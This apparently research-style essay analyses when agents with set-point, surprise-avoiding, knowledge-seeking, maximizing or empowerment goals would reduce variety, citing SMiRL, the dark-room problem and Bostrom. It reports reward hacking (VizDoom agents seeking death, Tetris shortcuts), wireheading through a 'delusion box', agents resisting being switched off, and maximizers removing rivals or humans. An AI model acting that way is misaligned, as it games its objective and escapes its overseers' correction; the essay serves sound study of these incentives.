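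These results are evidence against control by a system whose goal covers only the next few years. They are weaker evidence against reducing variety in general, because the managers in the models mostly moved variation from short periods to long ones instead of removing it. The waterbed effect limits feedback, and it can even strengthen the case for insulation or for action at the source, which can lower the variance at every frequency. But Carpenter and colleagues note that managers of a steady ecosystem would still learn less about how it behaves, and could no longer use rising variance as a warning that a collapse is near.

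### When the target is variety

A manager who wants a nature reserve to hold 200 species also has a set-point goal, but the quantity held constant is itself a measure of variety. Losing 10 species would miss the target by 10, and replacing the forest with a plantation of one kind of tree would miss it by far more. The manager therefore has an incentive to reduce yearly fluctuations in the number of species, but also to prevent the reserve from becoming more uniform.

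Keeping the number of species steady may also require conditions to vary. If some species need freshly burnt ground and others need old, shaded woodland, fires at different times and places keep both kinds alive, and a manager who put out every fire would miss the target. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the diversity of an ecosystem's responses to shocks may likewise depend on past disturbances. The formula r²σ² doesn't apply to such fires, because without them the outcome would change.

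However, the goal protects only the variety it measures. A manager judged on keeping the number of species at 200 could swap rare species for common ones that are easier to keep, put each in its own enclosure, and shut out visitors, whose behaviour is hard to predict. A target that listed particular species and habitats would rule out the swaps and the enclosures, but the manager would still have a reason to keep visitors out.

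## Goals that reward predictability itself

An agent whose goal is to avoid surprise might benefit from plainer wallpaper if it can see the walls, while a thermostat would gain nothing from it. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what it then observed. In base-2 logarithms, an observation with probability 1/2 has 1 bit of surprise, and one with probability 1/1,000 has about 10. Average surprise equals entropy when the model's probabilities are right.

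### Steady and unsurprising

Unlike a set-point goal, a goal of avoiding surprise applies to everything the agent observes and sets no target values. A thermostat set to 20°C fails if the room stays at 5°C, but an agent that has come to expect 5°C is hardly surprised by it.

The two goals also differ in how much they reward further calm. If an agent observes θ from the running example and has the right model of it, its average surprise is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), or about 4.05 bits when σ is 4. The mean doesn't appear in the formula, and every halving of σ saves one bit. A set-point controller that leaves half of each disturbance uncorrected gains less each time:

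| Change in σ | Set-point controller's gain | Surprise avoider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 2 | 3 | 1 bit |
| 2 to 1 | 0.75 | 1 bit |
| 1 to 0.5 | 0.19 | 1 bit |

The columns use different units, so only the pattern down each column matters. The set-point controller soon has little to gain from reducing the swings further, whereas the surprise avoider keeps gaining until they are too small for its sensors to detect.

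The surprise avoider can also reduce its average surprise by learning to predict its environment instead of making it less variable. If a forecast accounts for 12 of the 16 units of variance in θ, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of 2, and average surprise falls by one bit, to 3.05 bits.

Whether an agent gains from reducing variety depends on the model it uses to predict its environment. A traffic light that changes colour every minute is perfectly predictable under a model that uses the last colour. A model based only on how often red and green have appeared gives each a probability of 1/2, so its log loss stays at 1 bit per minute. Only an agent with the second model would gain if the light were stuck on red.

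### The SMiRL algorithm

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, turned surprise avoidance into a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Their agents receive no reward for any task. After each action, the agent observes the new state of its environment and receives

$$\text{reward} = \log p(\text{new state}),$$

where p is a probability model fitted to the states the agent has seen so far in the current episode. The algorithm then adds the new state to the record and refits the model. At the end of the episode it clears the record.

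In the video game Tetris, for example, the model stores the fraction of the time that each cell of the board has contained a block. The reward includes the natural logarithm of the probability of each cell's current state. If a cell has been full 10% of the time, finding it full lowers the reward by 2.3, and finding it empty lowers it by only 0.1. Like the model that counts traffic-light colours, this one ignores the order of events, so the agent gains from states that recur rather than from changes it could foresee. The agent also observes the model's current parameters and can learn that a state becomes more rewarding with each visit.

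Berseth and colleagues tested the algorithm in settings that grow disorderly unless someone acts. One was Tetris on a board 4 cells wide and 10 high, where pieces keep arriving and only completed rows disappear. After 3,000 training epochs, the agent played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents trained with ICM and RND, two algorithms that reward novelty, built increasingly varied heaps of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, the agent learned to dodge fireballs. The results for both games are averages over six training runs with different random seeds.

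In simulations with 12 seeds each, humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff, jump forward on a treadmill, and stay on a pedestal while random forces and flying boxes hit them. Falling produces unusual poses, so avoiding surprise meant staying upright, whereas novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff.

In the HauntedHouse test, enemies pursue the agent through a maze, and doors whose positions change between episodes lead to a safe room. Searching for the doors exposes the agent to unfamiliar sights, but the safe room is quiet for the rest of the episode. The trained agent accepted more surprise early on in return for much less later, but it discovered this strategy only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. The incentive to reach the room existed without the bonus, but the agent didn't explore enough to find the room.

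### How much surprise the agents could remove

To see which environments suit surprise avoidance, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy of the states that agents visited with the entropy under random play. The differences, averaged over three seeds, were:

| Game | Novelty-seeker (RND) minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefendTheLine (VizDoom) | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
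| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| TakeCover (VizDoom) | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Assault | 11.3 | −56.9 | −45.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| Carnival | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The paper calls an environment unstable when the sum is negative, meaning that random play already produces nearly as much entropy as a novelty-seeking agent can. The SMiRL column is more informative about the incentive to reduce variety because it shows how much entropy the agent removed. Gravitar counts as stable by the sum, yet the agent removed 26.5 units there. In River Raid, the agent ended up with more entropy than random play, so the algorithm failed at its objective.

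The agent's methods also varied. In Assault it hid on the left of the screen while shooting down ships, and in Carnival it reduced the number of moving objects. In both games it was rewarded for keeping the screen familiar, and shooting was one way to do that.

Some agents found easier ways to avoid surprise. In VizDoom, they tried to die as soon as possible because each death returned them to a familiar starting position, so the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris, quickly stacking every piece into one tower also kept entropy low because the game soon ended. The researchers made the episode continue after a loss and kept the old states on record, so that the agent would learn to clear rows. The skilful play is therefore evidence of what surprise avoidance produces after researchers have blocked these shortcuts.

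### Predictable office workers

In these games the surprises came from blocks, fireballs and enemies. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reward to the behaviour of simulated office workers. A controller sets hourly energy prices, and the workers shift their consumption in response. The controller is rewarded mainly for lowering the cost of the building's energy, but it also receives a SMiRL reward based on how familiar each day's pattern of consumption is.

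With this addition, the simulated workers used energy more consistently from day to day. The controller also converged faster, after about 50,000 steps instead of 110,000, and ended with equally low costs. The best weight on familiarity was about 0.12. A weight of 0.01 made no real difference, and 0.25 or more led to worse results than no addition.

Consumption became steady from day to day but remained uneven within each day. The controller pushed it into a peak just before the expensive hours, which Arnold and colleagues admit would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. The study shows a controller using prices to make the people in its model more predictable, though it doesn't show how real workers would respond.

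### Agents that also seek surprise

An agent whose goal is to avoid surprise has little reason to act where nothing changes on its own. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compares surprise-avoiding and surprise-seeking agents in two simple worlds. In Butterflies, where insects move at random, the surprise-avoiding agent caught them, because a caught butterfly no longer changes the scene, while the surprise-seeking agent left them flying. In Maze, where nothing moves except the agent, the surprise-avoiding agent stood still and the surprise-seeking agent found the exit.

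They then built an agent that chooses between the two rewards at the start of each episode. It favours whichever has moved the entropy of its states further, in percentage terms, from that of a random agent. Suppose random play gives an entropy of 10. If avoiding surprise can lower it to 4 and seeking surprise can raise it only to 13, the changes are 60% and 30%, and the agent learns to avoid surprise. Over five seeds, the agent settled on seeking surprise in Maze and on avoiding it in Tetris and a large version of Butterflies, where it caught more than half the insects. In a small version of Butterflies, both rewards moved entropy about equally, and the agent settled on seeking surprise. Results on simplified Atari games were mixed, partly because in some of them even an agent trained on the score has about the same entropy as a random one. The agent benefits from changing variety in either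 direction, so it reduces variety only where that is the larger change it can make.

PRIME, a successor described in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026), uses one reward instead of switching between two. It rewards the agent for surprise that the agent can learn to explain and penalizes randomness that no learning would remove. Suppose an unfamiliar place has 3 bits of expected surprise, of which 1 bit is irreducible. With the paper's penalty weight of 0.5, the place's value is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Once the agent has learned all it can there, only the irreducible bit remains and the value falls to −0.5, so a calmer place becomes preferable.

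Over 15 seeds, PRIME caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, against 2.71 for SMiRL and 2.29 for a random walker. At its best in Maze, PRIME reached the exit in 79% of episodes, compared with 1% for SMiRL. By the end of training its rate had fallen to 4%, as the theory predicts for an agent with nothing left to learn there. RND, which only seeks novelty, did well in both worlds, so these tests don't establish that an agent needs both directions.

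The butterfly result is also weak evidence for a calming phase. PRIME's record of familiar situations includes the number of butterflies still alive, so each catch puts PRIME in a less familiar situation. According to Furutanpey and Dustdar, this novelty was the main reason PRIME caught the butterflies. Curiosity can therefore lead an agent to remove the moving things from its world.

### The dark-room problem

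SMiRL's behaviour in Maze illustrates, on a small scale, an old objection to theories that living things avoid surprise. The best-known of these theories is the free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It holds that organisms persist by keeping free energy, an upper limit on surprise, low. Critics ask why, if this is true, animals don't find a dark, silent room and stay there.

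*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) answers the problem through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist replies that the sensations in a dark room have low entropy, but how surprising they are depends on the model that predicts them. Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 99% and darkness 1%. In the dark room, every look carries 6.6 bits of surprise. Outdoors, where it is light 99% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits, so the animal should leave. An animal whose model expects darkness should stay, and some species do live in caves.

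The reply works as long as the expectation of light doesn't change. But suppose the animal updates its model by counting, starting as if it had seen light 99 times and darkness once. After 900 looks in the dark room, it gives darkness a probability of 90%, and the next look carries only 0.15 bits of surprise. After roughly 10,000 looks, the total surprise in the room is smaller than the total outdoors, so an animal that planned that far ahead would go in. SMiRL's agents start each episode with almost no expectations and learn them from what happens, so they can adapt to the room much sooner.

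A fixed expectation does the work of a goal. If an agent permanently expects a quantity x to be normally distributed around m with standard deviation s, its surprise (in natural logarithms) is a constant plus

$$\frac{(x-m)^2}{2s^2},$$

which is the squared loss of a controller with set point m. Berseth and colleagues made use of this equivalence. When they started a Tetris agent's record with pictures of a checkerboard pattern, the agent arranged its blocks to match.

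Fixed expectations also protect variety less than the reply suggests. Someone who expects sun on 60% of days and rain on 40%, with each day independent, faces an average surprise of 0.97 bits a day in a climate that matches those expectations. Constant sun would bring only 0.74 bits a day, because the more likely weather is always less surprising. So an agent that expects a varied world may leave the dark room and still have a reason to make the world more uniform. To remove that reason, it would need a model in which monotony was unlikely, or an objective that penalized departures from the expected mixture. The physicist comes close to the first remedy by saying that a model of a changing world must include change.

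In the conversation, the information theorist raises a different worry, that avoiding surprise can explain any behaviour if any model is allowed. Four camera robots at a football stadium see the same patch of pink. All four minimize surprise, but they act differently because their models differ. One crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the edge of the patch. Another expects images to consist of blobs and does nothing. A third, whose model treats plain colour as improbable, wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

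The physicist answers that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. The philosopher objects that selection needs a niche and a timescale, and doubts that the free-energy principle supplies either. Friston and colleagues end without agreement. *The Problems with Prediction* separates the concerns the dark room raises, including whether the theory has empirical content, which niche an organism should occupy, and why it explores. The reply explains well why humans don't live in the dark, but it largely leaves open where the expectations that keep them out come from.

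Natural selection is a plausible answer to the dark-room objection for animals, because those that expected to sit in dark rooms starved. An artificial agent has no such history unless a designer provides one, so the objection still holds if the agent's only goal is low surprise. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that a reward without preferences lacks the inborn expectations that this answer relies on. Later versions of the theory make the preferences explicit. In *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, an agent avoids the dark room because its prior preferences favour the observations typical of its way of life. *EcoNet* (2025) plans household energy use with a similar objective, which balances reducing uncertainty against achieving goals. The incentive of these agents to reduce variety depends largely on their preferences.

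### Surprise in observations and uncertainty about the world

Even without inborn preferences, an agent may have a reason to leave the room if its reward depends on what it believes about things out of sight. Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Information is Power*, using a world with two rooms, one empty and the other containing two moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can stop a particle by tagging it.

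A simplified case with one particle, hopping at random among eight places, shows why the reward matters. Ignoring the agent's own movements, the three strategies give:

| Strategy | Surprise in what the agent sees | Uncertainty about where the particle is now | Spread of believed positions over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide in the empty room | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Watch the particle | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
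| Stop the particle | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that minimizes surprise in its observations can hide, which takes less effort than finding and stopping the particle. One that minimizes its present uncertainty can watch the particle. Only an agent that minimizes the spread of its beliefs over time has to stop it. Among the trained agents, the one rewarded for unsurprising observations often hid, the one rewarded for information found the particles and watched them, and the one rewarded for stable beliefs stopped them.

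The agent with stable beliefs understands the world best, but it also interferes with it most. Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate this with a goat that wanders out of view. The agent would look for the goat and then build a fence around it. They also point out that the agent has no reason to act on something its model doesn't represent, so teaching it about more of the world gives it more things to control.

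### Agents that can falsify their own inputs

An agent with access to its own sensors doesn't need the empty room to hide the particles from view. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box", a program between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can write this program itself and so choose what it observes. They consider idealized agents with unlimited computing power, and offer arguments rather than full proofs for what each would do.

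Their prediction-seeking agent gets 1 unit of utility whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. They argue that it would use the delusion box to produce a predictable sequence and shut out the real world, because learning that it has a box takes fewer mistakes than learning how the real world works. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, so a world with a prior probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 mistakes to learn. If worlds with a delusion box together have a prior probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, the agent needs only about 10 mistakes to become confident that it has one, and it can then stop learning about everything else.

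*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed a knowledge-seeking agent that explores its world without a teacher and gains by ruling out possible worlds. The agent cannot rule out anything about the world beyond the box by observing a sequence it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that the best knowledge-seeker would not use the box consistently.

An agent that seeks surprise can still stop exploring its surroundings. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker chooses actions that maximize the entropy of its inputs, which works in worlds without randomness but can fail in noisy ones. *AIXIjs* (2017) places such an agent beside a tile that emits random signals, and the agent watches the tile forever. A version rewarded for changes in its beliefs ignores the tile and explores.

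*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves a similar result for a machine whose alarm may ring once or never. At the start, an agent can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then goes dark. Or it can keep the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. Every agent that chooses optimally under a standard reward for surprise keeps the display, however much weight it gives to the future.

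Even a true knowledge-seeker has no lasting reason to maintain variety. It could take apart a forest to learn how it works, and would gain nothing from preserving species it already understood completely. Its advantage over the prediction-seeker is that it has to keep observing the world.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining an agent's utility over a model of the environment rather than over its inputs. Designers might use this remedy to stop a prediction-seeker from blinding itself. If the agent's model includes the delusion box, false signals no longer make it more certain about the world outside. But the agent that stopped the particles in the two rooms also had a goal defined over its beliefs about the world. When an agent seeks stability, the remedy keeps it from deceiving itself but also gives it a stronger reason to change its surroundings.

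### When the agent withdraws, shelters, blinds itself or changes the world

An agent that avoids surprise withdraws to a quiet place when its reward depends only on its own observations, it can reach such a place, and it has no fixed expectation that would make the place surprising. In Maze, all three conditions held where the agent already was. The fewer such places there are, the more reason an agent has to build a shelter. Suppose a shelter halves the swings in θ, which saves 1 bit of surprise per observation, but building it adds 50 bits. The savings offset the added surprise after 50 observations. An agent that plans 20 observations ahead should therefore not build the shelter, while one that plans thousands ahead could justify much larger construction projects.

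If an agent's reward depends on its inputs and it can edit them, blinding itself usually takes the least effort. Changing the world works better when disturbances reach the agent wherever it goes, as in Tetris, when its reward also covers things it can't see, or when its work keeps it in contact with the source of the surprises. The energy controller, for example, can't stop observing the office workers, so it has a reason to make their habits more regular.

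An agent that has blinded itself may still need to act on the world. Ring and Orseau extend their argument to agents whose code the environment can rewrite. The prediction-seeker then faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information to protect itself but gathering information brings prediction errors. They suggest that an agent with a goal defined by its observations, which faces a similar conflict, might find safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. If people could switch off a prediction-seeker's delusion box, it would have a reason to deal with that threat before it blinded itself.

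## Open-ended maximizing

A less varied environment benefits a surprise-avoiding agent almost by definition. It benefits an open-ended maximizer, for which more of something is always better, only if it brings the agent more of that thing. For example, an agent whose utility is θ would give up nothing to make θ steadier. A forecast of θ would also be useless to it if none of its decisions depended on θ. Bostrom (2012) notes in *The Superintelligent Will* that, in the standard models, information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to it.

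### Wanting more and disliking risk

If more is always better for an agent, it prefers a larger guaranteed outcome to a smaller one, but that doesn't determine how it ranks gambles. Suppose θ is 6 or 14 with equal probability, which gives the usual mean of 10 and standard deviation of 4. The agent can narrow the two possible values to 8 and 12, or remove the variation.

| Utility | θ is 6 or 14 | θ is 8 or 12 | θ is always 10 |
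|---|---|---|---|
| √θ | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
| θ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| θ² | 116 | 104 | 100 |

All three agents prefer 14 to 10 and 10 to 6, but the agent with utility √θ gains from less variation, the agent with utility θ is indifferent, and the agent with utility θ² loses. Specifying only that an AI should prefer more paperclips therefore doesn't determine whether it would want a steadier supply of steel.

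The curvature in this table comes from the agents' goals. It can also come from what an agent is able to do about θ.

### Profiting from instability

The firm in Oi's model sees the price before choosing its output. Its goal is linear, since it wants only a higher average profit, but steadier prices hurt it. Cutting the standard deviation of the price from 4 to 2 lowers its average profit from 58 to 52.

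The firm profits from price variation by producing more when the price is high and less when it is low. Its average output is 10 units however much the price varies. When the price has a standard deviation of 4, average revenue rises from 100 to 116. Average costs also rise, from 50 to 58, because uneven production is more expensive.

The gain depends on how much of the price variation the firm can foresee. If a forecast accounts for 12 of the 16 units of variance, the firm's average profit is 56. Removing the 4 units it can't foresee would leave its profit at 56, but removing the other 12 would reduce it to 50. The firm is therefore indifferent to price changes it can't anticipate and values those it can. It also needs some freedom to respond, but partial freedom is enough, since a firm that sees the price but can move its output only halfway from 10 to the best level also averages 56.

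Shalit, Schmitz and Zilberman (1982), in *Uncertainty, Instability, and the Competitive Firm*, call prices "unstable" if they vary and "uncertain" if the firm must also decide before it knows them. A firm that gathers information removes its own uncertainty, but prices in the industry move as much as before. Gathering information is better for Oi's firm than stabilizing prices, which would remove the profitable swings along with the uncertainty.

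Other agents gain from variation for similar reasons. Mandler (2017), in *Pure Advantage of Risk*, proves that riskier technologies raise an economy's expected output, because producers use a technology heavily if it turns out well and switch to alternatives if it turns out badly. Caballero's *On the Sign of the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* reports Richard Hartman and Andrew Abel's finding that a competitive firm invests more when prices are more uncertain, as long as its profit is convex in price. Caballero adds that risk aversion and missing insurance markets are likely to push investment the other way.

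Firms often cut back in uncertain times. Economist Writing Every Day cites findings by Baker, Bloom and Davis that industrial production falls when government policy becomes less predictable. But this doesn't show that each firm would be better off with less variation. Suppose a firm can pay 10 for a machine that will earn θ and can't be resold. Buying now gives an average profit of zero. If the firm can wait until it knows θ, and buys only when θ is above 10, its average profit is about 1.6 when θ has a standard deviation of 4, and 0.8 when the standard deviation is 2. The firm gains from the same variation that leads it to wait and invest less often. If waiting is expensive or a competitor might take the opportunity first, this advantage shrinks or disappears.

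An agent can also gain from variation because someone else bears the losses. Den Haan, Freund and Rendahl (2020) point out that limited liability makes the payoff to a firm's owners convex, so uncertainty raises the value of their shares. Suppose a firm will be worth θ and owes 10 to a lender. The owners keep whatever exceeds 10, and the lender absorbs any shortfall.

| Standard deviation of θ | Owners' average | Lender's average | Total |
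|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 9.2 | 10 |

Here variation creates no value, and reducing it just moves 0.8 from the owners to the lender. An AI that was rewarded for its successes but not penalized for its failures would have the same incentive as the owners, even if its designers thought they had given it a linear goal.

### Who pays for unstable prices

Before Oi's paper, Frederick Waugh showed in 1944 that buyers, too, would rather face varying prices than a steady price with the same mean, since they can buy more when prices are low. Together, the two results seem to imply that making prices vary could leave everyone better off. Samuelson (1972), in *The Consumer Does Benefit from Feasible Price Stability*, compared this idea to a perpetual-motion machine. Newbery and Stiglitz (1982), in *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices*, quote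 Samuelson's conclusion that "no bootstrap operation of manufactured price instability" could benefit both sides of a market that would otherwise be stable.

The problem appears in a small market where, at price p, firms supply p units and consumers buy 20 − p, so supply equals demand at a price of 10. An agency sets the price at 14 in one period and 6 in the next. At 14, firms supply 14 units and consumers buy 6, so the agency has to buy the other 8 for 112. At 6, firms supply 6 units and consumers want 14, so the agency sells its 8 stored units for 48.

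| | Change over the two periods |
|---|---|
| Firms | +16 |
| Consumers | +16 |
| Agency | −64 |
| Total | −32 |

The firms and the consumers each gain what Oi and Waugh predicted, but the agency loses twice as much as they gain together. If the agency stopped covering the difference between supply and demand, it couldn't keep the average price at 10 with these swings. Newbery and Stiglitz argue more generally that the mean price usually can't stay fixed, because average supply and demand change when prices become less stable.

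Oi's calculation still holds for a firm that takes price swings as given, but Samuelson's reply weakens any inference that profit-seeking agents would generally create instability. The firms in the example would lose 48 if they had to fund the agency themselves, and would gain only if someone else paid for it.

Newbery and Stiglitz also found that the reply has limits. If harvests already vary with the weather and farmers can't fully insure themselves, steadier prices can leave both farmers and consumers worse off. Suppose a harvest is 8 or 12 units with equal probability and consumers always spend 100 in total. The price is 12.50 after a poor harvest and about 8.33 after a good one, so farmers earn 100 either way. A scheme that stores part of the good harvests and fixes the price at 10 would give them 80 or 120. Their average income would still be 100, but farmers who dislike risk would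 be worse off because price changes would no longer offset the variation in the harvest.

Consumers also have mixed interests in price stability. *Consumers Surplus Price Instability and Consumer Welfare* (1980) shows that whether a consumer prefers an unstable price for a good depends on how demand responds to price and income, the good's share of the budget, and how strongly the consumer dislikes risk. Someone who can easily stock up or switch to another good can gain more from periods of low prices than someone who must buy the same amount every week.

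### Expected wealth and long-run growth

An agent that reinvests its gains can want ever more wealth and still have a strong reason to reduce variation. A 20% loss followed by a 20% gain leaves it with 0.8 × 1.2 = 96% of what it started with, although the average of the two returns is zero. If μ is the mean yearly return and σ its standard deviation, then over many years wealth typically grows at a yearly rate of about

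$$\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2.$$

With a mean return of 5%, typical growth is about 3% when σ is 20% and 4.5% when σ is 10%. For example, returns of +25% and −15% with equal probability have the higher standard deviation, and returns of +15% and −5% have the lower one. After 100 years, each unit of wealth becomes:

| Standard deviation of returns | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 131 | 21 |
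| 10% | 131 | 83 |

Expected wealth is the same in both rows because rare runs of good luck produce very large fortunes, which raise the average without affecting the median. An agent that maximizes expected wealth therefore gains nothing from less volatile returns. An agent that maximizes long-run growth, which amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth, would give up about 1.5 percentage points of mean return to reduce σ from 20% to 10%.

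The growth maximizer gains even more from calmer returns if it can borrow, because they make larger stakes worthwhile. If it can invest f times its wealth, borrow without interest and adjust its stake continually, its growth rate is fμ − f²σ²/2, which is highest at f = μ/σ². With σ at 20%, it should invest 1.25 times its wealth and grow at about 3.1% a year. With σ at 10%, it should invest five times its wealth and grow at 12.5% a year. The agent that maximizes expected wealth would borrow as much as it could at either value of σ.

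An agent with a linear goal can still have reason to prefer less variation if a single bad result can put it out of action. Suppose an agent earns θ in every period until θ first falls below 2. With a standard deviation of 4, θ falls below 2 in about 2.3% of periods, so the agent lasts about 44 periods on average and collects about 440. With a standard deviation of 2, θ falls below 2 about once in 31,600 periods, and the expected total is about 316,000. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future usually has a reason to still be around to pursue it. Such an agent therefore has reason to care about variation that threatens its survival, even if it would ignore the same variation in its earnings. A large reserve could protect it just as well, without making θ steadier.

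### Uniformity as a product

The standard example of an open-ended maximizer is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom uses it, along with an AI that calculates digits of pi, to argue that a highly intelligent system could have a goal that people would find pointless. The paperclip AI would have a reason to acquire resources without limit, since it could make more paperclips with more matter and energy.

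A world full of paperclips would be very uniform because the goal is *additive*, not because the AI dislikes variation. Each unit adds the same amount to the total whatever the other units are like. Suppose the AI has 100 tonnes of metal, and one design yields 1,000 paperclips per tonne while another yields 990. Using only the better design gives 100,000 paperclips, while an even split gives 99,500. The AI would abandon the second design for this 1% advantage, and would do the same for a much smaller one. Similarly, if the AI had an additive goal to maximize happiness, and one kind of mind produced slightly more happiness per unit of resources than any other, the best plan would be to fill the available space with copies of that mind.

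Additive goals would still leave some variety. The best design near a star may differ from the best one in a cold, dark region. A paperclip maximizer would need mines, factories and transport as well as paperclips, and Bostrom expects an AI with ample resources to build backup systems and defences too. An AI unsure which design was best would have reason to try several. Only the final product tends towards copies of one thing, and only where conditions are the same.

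Diminishing returns reverse the result. Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide among four kinds of thing, and the value of each kind is the square root of its amount. Putting everything into one kind gives √100 = 10. Putting 25 units into each gives 4 × √25 = 20. Even if one kind were worth twice the square root of its amount, the best way to divide 100 units between it and one other kind would be to put 80 into the more valuable kind and 20 into the other.

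This agent always values having more of each kind, so it is still an open-ended maximizer. If it could add kinds for free, it would spread its 100 units over as many as possible, since n kinds give a value of 10√n. If setting up each kind took effort worth 1 unit of value, it should stop at 25 kinds, for a net value of 50 − 25 = 25.

The concavity that makes this agent favour a mix of kinds also makes it favour stability over time. If the amount of each kind swung between 9 and 41 instead of staying at 25, the total value would average 18.8 instead of 20. An additive maximizer has no reason to favour either. Its world may become uniform, and it would accept wild swings in production for a slightly higher average.

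Diminishing returns preserve variety only among the kinds that the goal counts separately. An agent with diminishing returns on each of four species might cover a continent with only those four, in equal numbers. It would have no reason to prefer varied individuals to clones within each species.

### Removing rivals

A maximizer might remove other agents because they lower its expected result or because they are hard to predict. These motives can look the same from the outside. To distinguish them, suppose an agent with utility θ meets one of three rivals, each of which adds to θ or subtracts from it.

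| What the rival does each period | Average effect | Gain from removing the rival | Gain from making its effect constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes 0 or 4, with equal probability | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Adds 4 or takes 4, with equal probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent would remove the thief that never varies as readily as the erratic one, and it would ignore the rival that is erratic but harmless on average. But the agent with the concave V from the second section (V″ = −0.5) would gain 4 by removing that rival. Oi's firm would lose 8 by removing it, if the rival's actions moved the price and the firm saw the new price before producing.

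Unpredictability can still matter to an agent with a linear goal if it has to prepare. Suppose a rival raids the agent in half of all periods. Each undefended raid lowers the agent's payoff by 4, and using a shield that stops the raid lowers it by 1 per period. If the agent knows the schedule, it raises the shield only when needed and loses 0.5 per period on average. If it doesn't, its best policy is to always keep the shield up and lose 1 per period. Removing the rival would then save the agent 1 per period, half because the raids stop and half because it no longer has to guess when they will happen. A reliable warning would save 0.5 per period and halve the agent's reason to remove the rival.

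Bostrom's argument about people mainly concerns expected results. People could interfere with a powerful AI's plans, and they are made of matter it could use. An AI that cooperated with them would turn against them if it expected to get more digits of pi by destroying them than by continuing to cooperate. Becoming more predictable would not protect people from such an AI. They would be easier to defend against, but they would still take up resources the AI could use for something else.

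### Agents that maximize their own control

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed an open-ended goal other than a product or a sum of money. They looked for a single quantity that could stand in for many of the things animals and people pursue. Sugar lets a bacterium reach more places, high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. They defined empowerment as the most information an agent could send through its actions to its own sensors at a later time. An agent with no influence over what it senses has zero empowerment.

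In symbols, with A for the agent's actions and S for what it senses afterwards,

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(A)} \big[H(S) - H(S \mid A)\big].$$

H(S) is the entropy of the results, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the result that remains once the agent's action is known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. Suppose it has four actions, each with a different result. Mixing them evenly gives results with an entropy of 2 bits and leaves no uncertainty once the action is known, so empowerment is 2 bits. Now suppose that half the time, each action produces the next action's result instead of its own, with the fourth producing the first's. The results can still have an entropy of 2 bits, but 1 bit of uncertainty remains after each action, so empowerment falls to 1 bit. The agent can now reliably tell apart only two of its actions by their results, such as the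 first and the third.

An empowered agent needs variety that it controls. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that, if nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can reach. They introduce the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would say is better to own than not, even with no bottle to open. The corkscrew counts even if it is never used, because empowerment measures what an agent could do rather than what it does. Unlike a knowledge-seeking agent, an empowerment maximizer can be content to leave most of the world unexplored if it has enough control where it is.

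Variety that the agent doesn't control lowers empowerment only if it obscures which action leads to which result. A wall that changes colour at random would raise the average surprise of an agent that could see it, but it wouldn't affect the agent's empowerment if the agent could still tell which of its four actions had which result. Random variation also doesn't lower empowerment if the agent can see it before acting. If a visible switch determines whether all four results will slip, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment whatever the switch's position, because it can work out each result in advance. If it can't see the switch, it has 1 bit. It could then gain from a forecast, like the firm that must choose its output before it sees the price.

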